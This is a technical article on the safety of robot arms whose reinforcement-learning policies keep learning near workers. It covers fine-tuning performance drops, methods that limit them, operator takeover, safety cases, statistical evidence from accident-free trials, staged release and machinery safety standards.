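A learning curve usually plots the average score of several runs against training time. Suppose ten arms train separately, each beside a worker, and each is evaluated ten times. Each arm scores 80 on nine evaluations and collapses to 0 on the other, and no two arms collapse at the same evaluation. The average is always 72, so the curve is flat even though every worker was beside an arm when it collapsed. Drawdown, which measures how far each run falls from its own best score so far, is 80 points in nine of the ten runs. It is zero in the tenth because that arm collapsed at its first evaluation, when it had no earlier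 score to fall from.

The curve may also describe a less erratic policy than the one the robot runs. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated soft actor-critic using its mean action instead of a random sample. OpenAI's guide does the same at test time and notes that this tends to improve performance. But the robot samples its actions randomly while it learns, so a person nearby is exposed to the more erratic behavior. Chan and colleagues avoided this difference in their training measurements by scoring the policy as it explored.

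Averaging can hide a dangerous attempt even within a single run. Tetteh and Fleming report training cost as a mean over the last 100 completed attempts. If 99 attempts have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 300, the mean is 12.9, which is below their limit of 25. The force limit for a worker's hand applies to each contact, so a handover that crushes a finger violates it even if the other 99 are gentle.

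## Why can a working policy get worse when it starts learning again?

A robot that starts with a trained policy skips the random first phase of learning from scratch. But when it resumes learning, its performance often falls well below the starting level before it improves. This drop may surprise people because the robot had been working well.

Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the drop as

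(min(p₁, p₂, …) − p₀) / p₀,

where p₀ is the policy's score before fine-tuning, and p₁, p₂ and so on are its scores in the episodes, or attempts, during fine-tuning. A policy that starts at 80 and scores 20 in its worst episode has a drop of −75%. The measure works best when scores are graded. If an attempt scores either 1 or 0 and the policy starts with a 90% success rate, a single ordinary failure gives −100%, even if the policy hasn't changed at all.

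### How far performance falls, and for how long

Wang and colleagues tested four ways of fine-tuning near-optimal policies for simulated bodies, averaging their main results over 15 runs. One method was plain soft actor-critic. The other three added protection in the form of a frozen copy of the old policy, a penalty for departing from it, or a group of ten critics. Performance dropped with every method in at least one of the two tasks. The frozen copy may have helped so little because the program chose between the old and new policies using learned value estimates, which were unreliable.

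They then used soft actor-critic to fine-tune policies of three quality levels in three tasks. In two of the tasks, every policy fell to near-random performance before recovering. In the third, the better policies fell further. All of them eventually beat soft actor-critic trained from scratch, so an engineer who compared only the final scores would count the fine-tuning as a success.

In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 24 simulated runs took a median of 12,000 steps to recover their starting performance, and all of them had recovered by 38,000 steps. On a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that would take 20 minutes and a little over an hour, respectively.

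The drop also occurs on some real robots. When As and colleagues let robots update a simulator-trained policy from the first episode, performance fell noticeably on the four-legged robot and the race car, but the Franka arm learned without trouble. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such drops vary with the algorithm, its settings and the environment. A smooth start on one robot is therefore weak evidence that another robot will start smoothly.

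### Why the policy gets worse

Wang and colleagues sort the usual explanations into three groups, one of which is forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on handovers at one end of the bench can make it worse at handovers at the other.

Another reason is that the data changes. The critic learned from demonstrations or a simulator, but now has to judge what the current policy does in the real workplace. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, observed this in a simulated kitchen task. As they removed the old data from training, the critic's errors stayed small on the new data but grew on the old. With no old data, two common methods fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered.

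The last explanation is that the critic overestimates the value of states it has never seen. A toy example from Wang and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows how much damage a single step can do. Suppose the tool-passing arm has a practised handover, action a₀, worth 1. An untried route, a₁, is worth 0 because it leads to a position from which the handover always fails. The critic's estimate for a₁ starts at 0, but its estimate for that position is an arbitrary 5 because the training data never included it.

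The discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway towards its new target. One day the arm explores and tries a₁. The new estimate for a₁ is

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

This is higher than 1, so the arm now takes the bad route. The handover fails, which halves the estimate for the unfamiliar position to 2.5, but the correction takes several more episodes to reach a₁.

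| Episode | Action | Estimate for a₁ afterwards | Estimate for the new position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁, by exploration | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | a₁, by preference | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | a₁, by preference | 1.69 | 0.63 |
| 4 | a₁, by preference | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| 5 | a₁, by preference | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 6 | a₀, by preference | 0.70 | 0.16 |

One exploratory step has caused four more bad episodes. The estimate of 5 was implausible because a handover can earn at most 1. Capping every estimate at 1 would have kept a₁ at 0.45 after the first update, but it would not have helped an arm whose practised handover was worth only 0.4, which is less than 0.45.

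Similarly, in the full experiments, soft actor-critic had moved after 10,000 updates towards actions that the original critic scored highly but the original policy avoided. This suggests that those actions were missing from the training data.

Values that are too low can also cause a drop, because the critic again ranks a worse action above a better one. Many methods that learn from a fixed set of data push down the values of actions outside it so that the policy avoids them. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this caution backfires when the robot starts to practise. Suppose the familiar handover is worth 0.8 but the critic estimates it at 0.1. The arm tries a clumsy handover worth 0.3, and the critic learns its true value and now rates it above the familiar one.

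### Correcting the critic first

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, puts a floor under the critic's cautious estimates. The older method it builds on, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of the policy's own actions and raises those of the actions in the data. Cal-QL changes this term to

E[max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))] − E_data[Q(s, a)],

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually whatever produced the data. Once an estimate falls below V^μ, the term stops pushing it down. If the recorded handovers were worth 0.6 on average, the familiar handover stays at about 0.6 or above, and the clumsy one at 0.3 no longer looks attractive.

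Over 11 simulated tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL and from 42 to 71 with conservative Q-learning. The difference was largest when a robot hand had to turn a pen. On that task, the older method, conservative Q-learning, fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

Cal-QL's change takes one line of code, but the method depends on suitable data. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) gave Cal-QL only successful demonstrations, and it failed completely on one of their two groups of simulated tasks. They attribute this to the lack of failed attempts in the data. This is a limitation for robots because their owners often have only demonstrations.

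Zhou and colleagues correct the critic with fresh data instead. Their method, WSRL, runs the old policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and records the results before it starts updating the networks. The critic's first updates therefore use data from situations the robot is actually in. Continuing to train on the old data also prevents a collapse, but they found that it slows later learning.

On a real Franka arm inserting a block with pegs into a frame, WSRL raised success from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes. The warm-up took 11 of those minutes, during which the robot behaved as before and learned nothing. A comparison system with the same old data but no pre-trained policy succeeded in 0 out of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. The 20 out of 20 result is encouraging, but a policy that fails 10% of the time would still succeed 20 times in a row about one time in eight. In simulation,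 WSRL's performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. Zhou and colleagues think some initial loss may be unavoidable when a small change in an action can turn success into failure.

A warm-up was not enough for As and colleagues. On all three of their robots, learning stayed unstable if the policy changed after every critic update. It became stable when they updated the policy only once per 20 critic updates and in smaller steps. Their analysis explains why. The critic's error distorts each policy update by at most

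β c q^M e,

where β is the size of the policy's steps, c is how strongly the policy update depends on the critic, and e is the critic's error. Each critic update multiplies that error by at most q, a number below 1, and M is the number of critic updates before the policy changes. If q is 0.9, one update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. The formula is an approximation for small errors, however, and a move from simulator to workplace can produce large ones.

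### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

Another approach leaves the critic's errors alone and restricts what they can do to the robot's behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) penalises the new policy for differing from the old one during the vulnerable early phase, then gradually removes the penalty. Policy Decorator goes further and never changes the old policy at all. Yuan and colleagues freeze it and train a small second network whose output they add to the old policy's action:

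action = π_base(s) + π_res(s), with each part of π_res between −α and α.

The program adds the correction with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, so the new network's random early output seldom reaches the motors.

In eight simulated manipulation tasks, this brought success close to 100% in nearly every case. Without a bound on the correction, random exploration often ruined tasks that needed precision, and introducing the correction too quickly could make learning fail completely. The method can only refine a policy that already works fairly well, since a small α leaves large mistakes uncorrected. The robot must also run the large frozen model while it learns, which is slow.

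Similar designs now run on real robots. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* also learns corrections on top of a frozen policy. According to a summary of that work, real-world success rose from about 14–23% to 64% after 15 to 76 minutes of robot data. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) sets the correcting network's starting weights to zero, so the robot's first actions are almost exactly those of the old policy. Its robots often failed by getting stuck, for instance by pushing the gripper against a block they were meant to grasp, which would clamp a person's hand if it were in the block's place.

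*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides each episode between two policies. The old policy acts for the first h steps, and the learning policy acts for the rest. At the start of training, h is large, so the learning policy controls only the end of the episode. Each time performance passes a threshold, h gets smaller and the learning policy takes over earlier.

The threshold is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues found that the best threshold for a near-optimal starting policy differed from the best one for a mediocre policy, and an engineer could find it only by trial and error in the place where the robot works. Their automatic version replaces the threshold with a running estimate of how well the combined policy would perform, and lets the old policy improve cautiously. Across nine simulated settings with 15 runs each, it improved about as much as soft actor-critic with a much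 smaller drop in performance, though the drop was slightly larger than with a cautious method that learned more slowly. With a near-optimal starting policy in one task, the learner ended up controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps.

Jump-Start has a drawback near people that could not have appeared in those simulations. It explores at the end of the episode because a mistake there has little time to affect the score, but in a handover that is when the gripper is next to the worker's hand. A designer using this method for the tool-passing arm would need to end the learning episode before the arm came within reach of the worker, or leave the last part of the movement to the old policy.

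### Vision-language-action models on real robots

By 2026, several teams had fine-tuned vision-language-action models on real robots in minutes or hours. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combined calibrated values with a warm-up, then trained the policy mainly on actions that the critic scored above average. On six tasks with a Franka arm, including opening a drawer and inserting a USB plug, average success rose from 48.3% to 98.3% without human corrections, and the average attempt fell from 115 steps to 39. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shorter attempts partly to less hesitation, but the arm could also have moved faster, which would matter to anyone within reach.

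*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses a small network to edit the large model's actions. With at most 10 minutes of robot data and no human intervention during training, average success rose from 42% to 97%.

These before-and-after figures don't show how badly the robots behaved in between. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence on this comes from simulation, where performance fell immediately if they left out the warm-up. *VLA-Precision* (2026) notes a related problem in an earlier method, ConRFT. ConRFT reached 96.3% success in 45 to 90 minutes, but optimizing for high critic scores made the model lose some of its earlier ability and let the policy drift.

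Longer training also exposes people to the changing policy for longer. According to *VLA-Precision*, the method in *RL Token* (2026) needs 400 to 1,000 practice episodes per task. If a person resets the scene by hand, they must reach into the workspace hundreds of times. *WoVR* (2026) avoids much of this by letting the policy practise in a learned model of the world. The drop in performance can then happen in software, but the updated policy must still be used in the real workplace for the first time.

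### Human takeover

An operator who overrides a failing policy also shows the robot what to do instead. HIL-SERL, a system built by Luo and colleagues around such corrections, stores them alongside the robot's own experience. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on the real robot. In tasks that involve contact, the low-level controller limits the commands that reach the arm. For fast movements, such as flipping an object in a pan, the policy commands forces directly.

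Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, apply takeover to robots that are already at work. In their system, Sirius, an operator watches the robot continuously and steps in when needed. Sirius then retrains the policy by imitation, giving extra weight to the operator's actions and little weight to what the robot did just before each takeover. Sirius has no critic, so inflated values cannot mislead the policy. On real hardware, it improved the policy's success rate by 27% over the best earlier methods.

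A robot should need less help as its policy improves. In *ARMADA* (2025), two rounds of fine-tuning cut the intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA needed more help at the start. Wan and colleagues describe a later version of Sirius for fleets of robots. Its learned monitor predicts failures and calls for help less readily as the policies improve. If an update then made a policy worse, the monitor would still call for help less readily, just when the robot needed closer supervision.

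Relying on an operator to take over keeps a person near the robot when it is least reliable, because the operator needs a clear view of the gripper. If the operator takes half a second to react and the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the arm travels 25 centimetres before the takeover begins. That reaction may be fast enough to save the task, but it is too slow to protect a hand 10 centimetres away.

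An operator who rescues every failing attempt can also hide a decline in the policy, because the success rate stays high. A factory where operators can take over should therefore track how often they step in, as well as how many tasks the robot completes.

### Can any of these remedies limit the worst episode?

None of the remedies guarantees a limit on how bad a single episode can be. Most of the evidence for them is an improvement in average scores, and the one formal guarantee among them covers a total. Nakamoto and colleagues prove a bound on Cal-QL's cumulative regret,

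Reg(K) = E Σ [V*(s) − V^{π_k}(s)],

which adds up the gap between the best possible policy and the robot's policy over K rounds of practice. Suppose the best policy scores 1 and the total regret over 1,000 episodes is 50. The robot may have scored 0.95 every time, or it may have scored 1 in 950 episodes and 0 in the other 50. The bound treats these two histories as equal, and it does not measure force or speed at all.

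Policy Decorator's cap on the correction comes closest to a firm limit. Suppose a full command moves the gripper 5 centimetres per step, the robot takes 10 steps a second, and α is 0.1. The correction can then add at most 5 millimetres per step in any one direction, or 0.05 metres per second. But ten such steps in the same direction could shift the gripper 5 centimetres, to a place where the frozen policy has never been. The cap limits how far each command departs from the frozen policy's command, but it doesn't limit what the frozen policy does from that new position.

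Keeping the old policy as a fallback, as *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* recommends, limits the number of bad episodes. In the toy example, a program that switched back after one failure would have prevented the other four, but not the first. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) tries to intervene before a failure by switching to a recovery policy whenever the predicted risk of an action passes a threshold. That works only if the prediction is right, and a learned prediction is least reliable in states the robot has never visited.

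The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that once a pre-trained policy starts to collect new data, the robot has to meet the same safety requirements as any other system that learns while it operates.

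## How do safety cases deal with the learning phase?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. For the tool-passing arm, the main claim might be that the arm will not injure the worker at this bench during handovers. An engineer splits that claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or proof can support each one. A smaller claim might be that the gripper never hits a trapped hand at more than 0.22 metres per second. The engineer also writes down the assumptions, for example that nobody rests their head on the bench. Anyone who doubts the main claim can then say which assumption or evidence they doubt.

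A safety case covers one particular system, and a policy that is still learning soon becomes a different system. Engineers can let the policy finish learning away from people and argue only that the finished version is safe. Otherwise they have to argue that every change the robot makes to its own behaviour will be safe, which is much harder.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for arguing that a finished model is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages.

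The work starts with scoping, in which engineers decide which of the whole robot's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. If a conventional speed limiter already protects the worker, they have less to prove about the policy. In the second stage, they make those requirements measurable. In the third, data management, they decide what the training and test data must contain. Developers then train several candidate models, log their decisions and choose the model that best meets the requirements. In the fifth stage, people independent of the developers verify that model on data the developers have never seen. Finally, engineers install the model in the robot, test the two together and monitor the model's errors during use. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

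According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications of the process in healthcare, cars and aerospace. But Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

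### A delivery vehicle as a worked example

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. The biggest change is in data management. Because the learner's own actions produce its data, engineers write separate plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting datasets. The developers do not see the verification plan while they work.

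The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 time steps. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie in random positions around it. The vehicle has three requirements:

- It reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, which could damage its cargo.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

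People come into the example only through the collision limit, because someone has to go and fetch a damaged vehicle.

The policy turns 48 distance readings into two wheel speeds. Its reward grows as the vehicle approaches the goal. There is a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a penalty a hundred times larger for a collision. The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes and then ran 1,000 internal trials. A separate team ran 500 more trials with random layouts, and another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

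| Requirement | Internal trials (1,000) | Independent trials (500) | Independent trials near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones: at most 20 steps | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers counted the internal results as a pass. But in targeted trials that started the vehicle close to an obstacle, it missed the targets for arrivals and for time in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage to revise the plans. The average over all layouts had hidden this weakness because a vehicle in a random layout rarely starts that close to an obstacle. For the tool-passing arm, a similar test would start with a hand already beside the gripper.

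### What happens to early variance

In this example, the erratic early phase happens in a simulator. The developers plot the reward, arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones for each of the 500 episodes, and use the curves to decide whether the policy has stabilized or needs more training. They may train several candidates, but they send only the best one to the verification team.

Imrie and colleagues do not ask how many random seeds the developers tried, and they do not limit how much the resulting policies may differ or how far performance may fall during training. This omission may do little harm if the factory installs exactly the policy that passed verification, since the discarded policies never run near anyone. But it matters if someone later repeats the training recipe and assumes the old verification still applies, because policies from one recipe can differ as widely as Tetteh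 and Fleming's did.

A wide spread also makes picking a lucky candidate more likely. Suppose ten candidates all have a true arrival rate of 59%, just below the requirement. Each has about a 23% chance of scoring 60.2% or better in 1,000 trials, so there is about a 93% chance that at least one will. Fresh trials by an independent team correct for this because luck in the internal trials does not carry over to them.

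A research project for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes a task on verifying the robustness and stability of learning algorithms as well as finished models. Regulators could similarly require robot developers to report the worst of, say, twenty training runs alongside the one they chose.

Imrie and colleagues accept that some policies will need further training on the real robot, because simulators are imperfect. They explain what the data from that training should cover, but set no safety requirement for the training itself. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that a trainer standing beside the robot during this training is safe.

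### How much the trials prove

A score of 60.2% does not establish a 60% requirement. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.602 ± 1.96 √(0.602 × 0.398/1,000) = 0.602 ± 0.030,

or about 57% to 63%. The vehicle would have needed a score of about 63% to put the whole interval above the requirement. If its true rate is 60.2%, the developers would need about 230,000 trials to show that it passes.

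The verification team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, which gave an arrival rate of 60.4%. Even if that figure were a plain success rate over 5,000 trials, its interval would run from 59.0% to 61.8%, which includes values below 60%. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because the 57.6% rate there comes from only 250 trials. Its interval is about 51% to 64%, so the true rate could still be above 60%.

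The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones in every mission, but the published results give only averages. If two out of three missions avoided the zones and the third spent 48 steps in them, the average would be 16 steps, but a third of all missions would break the limit.

The collision limit has better support. The internal result of 7.56% has an interval of about 6% to 9%, which is below 10%, but near the obstacle the interval extends to about 11%. The 7.56% cannot be a simple count, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

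Engineers can also make mistakes when they turn a requirement into mathematics. The paper's formulas swap the numbers for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle". As printed, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to arrive in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint. Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification that each formula matches its requirement, and someone checking that justification would probably notice the swap.

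### Evidence from trials without an accident

One collision in ten missions would be unacceptable for an arm beside a worker. The engineer would hope to see no injuries at all in the trials, and the question is then how much a clean record proves. If each handover has a probability p of causing an injury, independently of the others, the probability of n clean handovers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

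(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes n handovers without injuring anyone, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate at about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for samples of more than 30. After 300 injury-free handovers, the upper bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million injury-free handovers, or 6,250 working days for one arm making a handover every minute, eight hours a day.

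The amount of testing required is even less practical for cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, that 100 cars would have to drive non-stop for 12.5 years without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more than about one death per 100 million miles.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred handovers of the same spanner to the same patient worker are closer to one trial repeated 300 times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with a sceptic who doesn't. As failure-free trials accumulate, the first assessor's confidence approaches certainty. The sceptic's confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls, because a long unbroken run is also what one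 would expect if successes and failures came in long streaks.

Someone also has to notice the failures and record them properly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a safety monitor's errors without recording their type. On the tool-passing arm, such a log would not distinguish a needless stop from a missed hand. They found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

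### When the policy changes

An injury-free record is evidence only about the policy that produced it. Suppose an arm completes 3,000 handovers without an injury, but receives a new policy after every 20. The record limits the average injury rate across those 150 policies to about 0.1%. Each policy has only 20 trials, which limit its own injury rate to about 14%, and the next policy has no trials yet.

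IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are the same as before. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record is still relevant. They studied how much of that record an assessor can still use if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse.

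That reason is strong when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing machine because, barring rare surprises, the new machine can fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Retraining doesn't provide this assurance, since the policy may lose some of its earlier abilities.

Even with good reason to believe that the new context is no more dangerous, most of the old evidence loses its value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They also count retraining as a change of context, but leave the calculation for software changes to future work.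 The result would probably be less favourable for a robot that has just resumed learning, because performance often falls at that point and 90% confidence that the new policy is no worse would be hard to defend.

Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A company could do this for a monthly release, but hardly for a fleet that updates as often as the one in *Learning while Deploying*. One of the tests they suggest, shadow deployment, is easy enough to repeat often. The new model computes outputs from live sensor data while a proven system stays in control. On the tool-passing arm, this would reveal a new policy that commands a lunge at the start of a handover, but not an error that appears only after the policy's own movements have taken the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

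### Arguing that a robot changes itself safely

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined an argument for systems that keep learning while they work. Their main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, depends on four smaller ones:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When learning changes the system's behaviour, the change introduces no new hazard.
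- If a safe change is impossible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. The claim about safe changes is the hardest to support, and they acknowledge that wrong decisions are especially likely early in operation. For the tool-passing arm, the claim would have to cover every update, including those that make performance worse. An engineer who cannot support it has to rely on the arm reaching a fail-safe state in time, whatever the new policy commands. That is also demanding, because an arm that stops moving can still leave a person's hand pinned.

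Bragg and Habli are wary of restricting learning too tightly. A robot that is never allowed to do anything wrong could fail to learn which actions are dangerous, and its designers may be too pessimistic about what is safe. They suggest letting the robot make its mistakes in simulation, although they recognise that simulated and real environments differ.

Once the robot is at work, they want it to watch for leading indicators, warning signs that come before an accident. For the arm, one such sign could be that the closest distance between the gripper and the worker's face is gradually shrinking. They also discuss dynamic safety cases, in which engineers and software revise the argument as operating data arrive. In the extreme version, which they call highly contentious, the robot would write its own safety case. That seems a poor fit for early learning, because the robot would be judging its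 safety partly by value estimates that are least reliable at that stage.

### Staged release

Any safety case written before a robot goes to work may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can fail. Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect of doubt with a safety argument that puts the chance of an accident at 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻², the overall chance is

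0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Clean operation under close supervision gradually reduces that doubt.

Developers therefore often release a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast they can expand. An assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability q each time it operates. After m clean operations, the probability that the next n will also be clean is

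R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(m+n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^m].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest. That value lies in the middle of the range, because a system that failed often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably survive the next stage too. If P is 0.9 and the next stage is five times as long as all past operation, the lowest possible R is 0.94.

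| Length of the next stage, relative to all past operation | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50% |
| 1 times | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

Suppose engineers are 82% confident that the arm's safety system has no dangerous fault, and they want a 95% chance of no mishap as they extend its operation. After 1,000 handovers without a mishap they can allow another 1,000, and after 2,000 they can allow another 2,000. If they want a 99% chance, they need much stronger initial confidence. Even with 98% initial confidence, they could extend operation only about fivefold at a time.

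A growing fleet quickly uses up the operating time that its past record justifies. In one example, five factory vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. With initial confidence of 92%, those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. That would last the original five vehicles ten more years, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the margin above 15 months.

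*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. Test flights before certification cannot justify confidence in an aircraft model's whole working life, which may include 100 million flights or more. They may be enough to justify confidence in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and those flights then provide evidence for the next period.

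A single mishap invalidates this kind of argument because it proves the system has a fault. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption is realistic for vehicles with fixed tasks in factories and mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing critical functions. It doesn't hold for a policy that keeps learning, because every update changes the system.

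The component that prevents injuries does not have to learn. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a safety monitor, such as one that brakes when an obstacle gets too close, could be simple enough to have a good chance of being free of dangerous faults. Engineers could then build confidence in the monitor, which stays fixed, while the policy continues to learn.

This works best if the monitor has no dangerous fault. If it has a blind spot near the edge of the bench, for example, the old policy may seldom have moved the arm there. An updated policy might move it there every few minutes, and the monitor's clean record would then overstate the safety of the next stage. A cautious factory would therefore return to a few closely supervised arms after each large update, even if the monitor had not changed.

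## What do robot standards and laws require of a controller that learns?

Robot standards have long relied on safety equipment that works separately from the controller doing the task. Engineers adopted this arrangement because ordinary controllers are complicated and sometimes fail, and it suits learning controllers for the same reason. European law now adds rules for machines that learn, but the central term in those rules still has no agreed meaning.

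### Safety functions and how rarely they may fail

Functional safety starts with a list of safety functions, which are protective jobs whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. For the tool-passing arm, one might keep the gripper below 0.22 metres per second wherever it could trap a hand, and another might stop the arm when someone leans across the bench. The part of the control system that performs each function has its own sensors and can cut power to the motors, whatever the policy commands.

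ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they fail in a way that leaves people unprotected.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
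| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The level a machine needs depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the hazard. If a serious injury is possible and the worker is often within reach, the standard's risk graph gives level d when the worker has a fair chance of avoiding the hazard, and level e when there is almost no chance. Erratic movements are hard to avoid, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that an arm in its first hours of learning needs safety functions ten times as reliable as it will need later.

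An erratic policy also relies on its safety functions more often. Suppose the speed limiter fails one afternoon and the fault goes unnoticed until a daily check the next morning. If the policy commands a speed above the limit about once a year, a nearby worker will almost certainly be unharmed. If it does so every few minutes, the robot could injure someone that afternoon.

Engineers usually calculate these failure rates from the parts of the system. Suppose either of two channels can stop the arm, each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a daily check finds any dead channel. The rate at which both fail by chance between the same two checks is about

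(10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through a power surge, they add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is within level d, and nearly all of it comes from these simultaneous failures.

A learned policy does not fit this calculation. Its mistakes come from its weights, not from wear, so no manufacturer can publish a failure rate for them. A second copy of the network would not help, because it would make the same mistake on the same camera image. For ordinary safety software, the standard relies on engineers to write a specification, review the code and test it against each requirement. Engineers cannot review a policy's weights in the same way, because nobody can identify which ones stop it from squeezing a trapped hand.

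The remaining option is testing. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million failure-free hours to support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the highest rate that level d allows. At 60 robot-hours per run, the fleet in *Learning while Deploying* would need 50,000 runs, and the policy could not change during them.

Engineers therefore rarely count a learned policy as a safety function. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission's machinery expert group that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. The representative also knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI (minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2025).

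### Which standard covers which robot

The applicable robot standard depends on where the robot works and whether it has to balance.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces built around them | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal or commercial use | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, to replace the 2014 edition |
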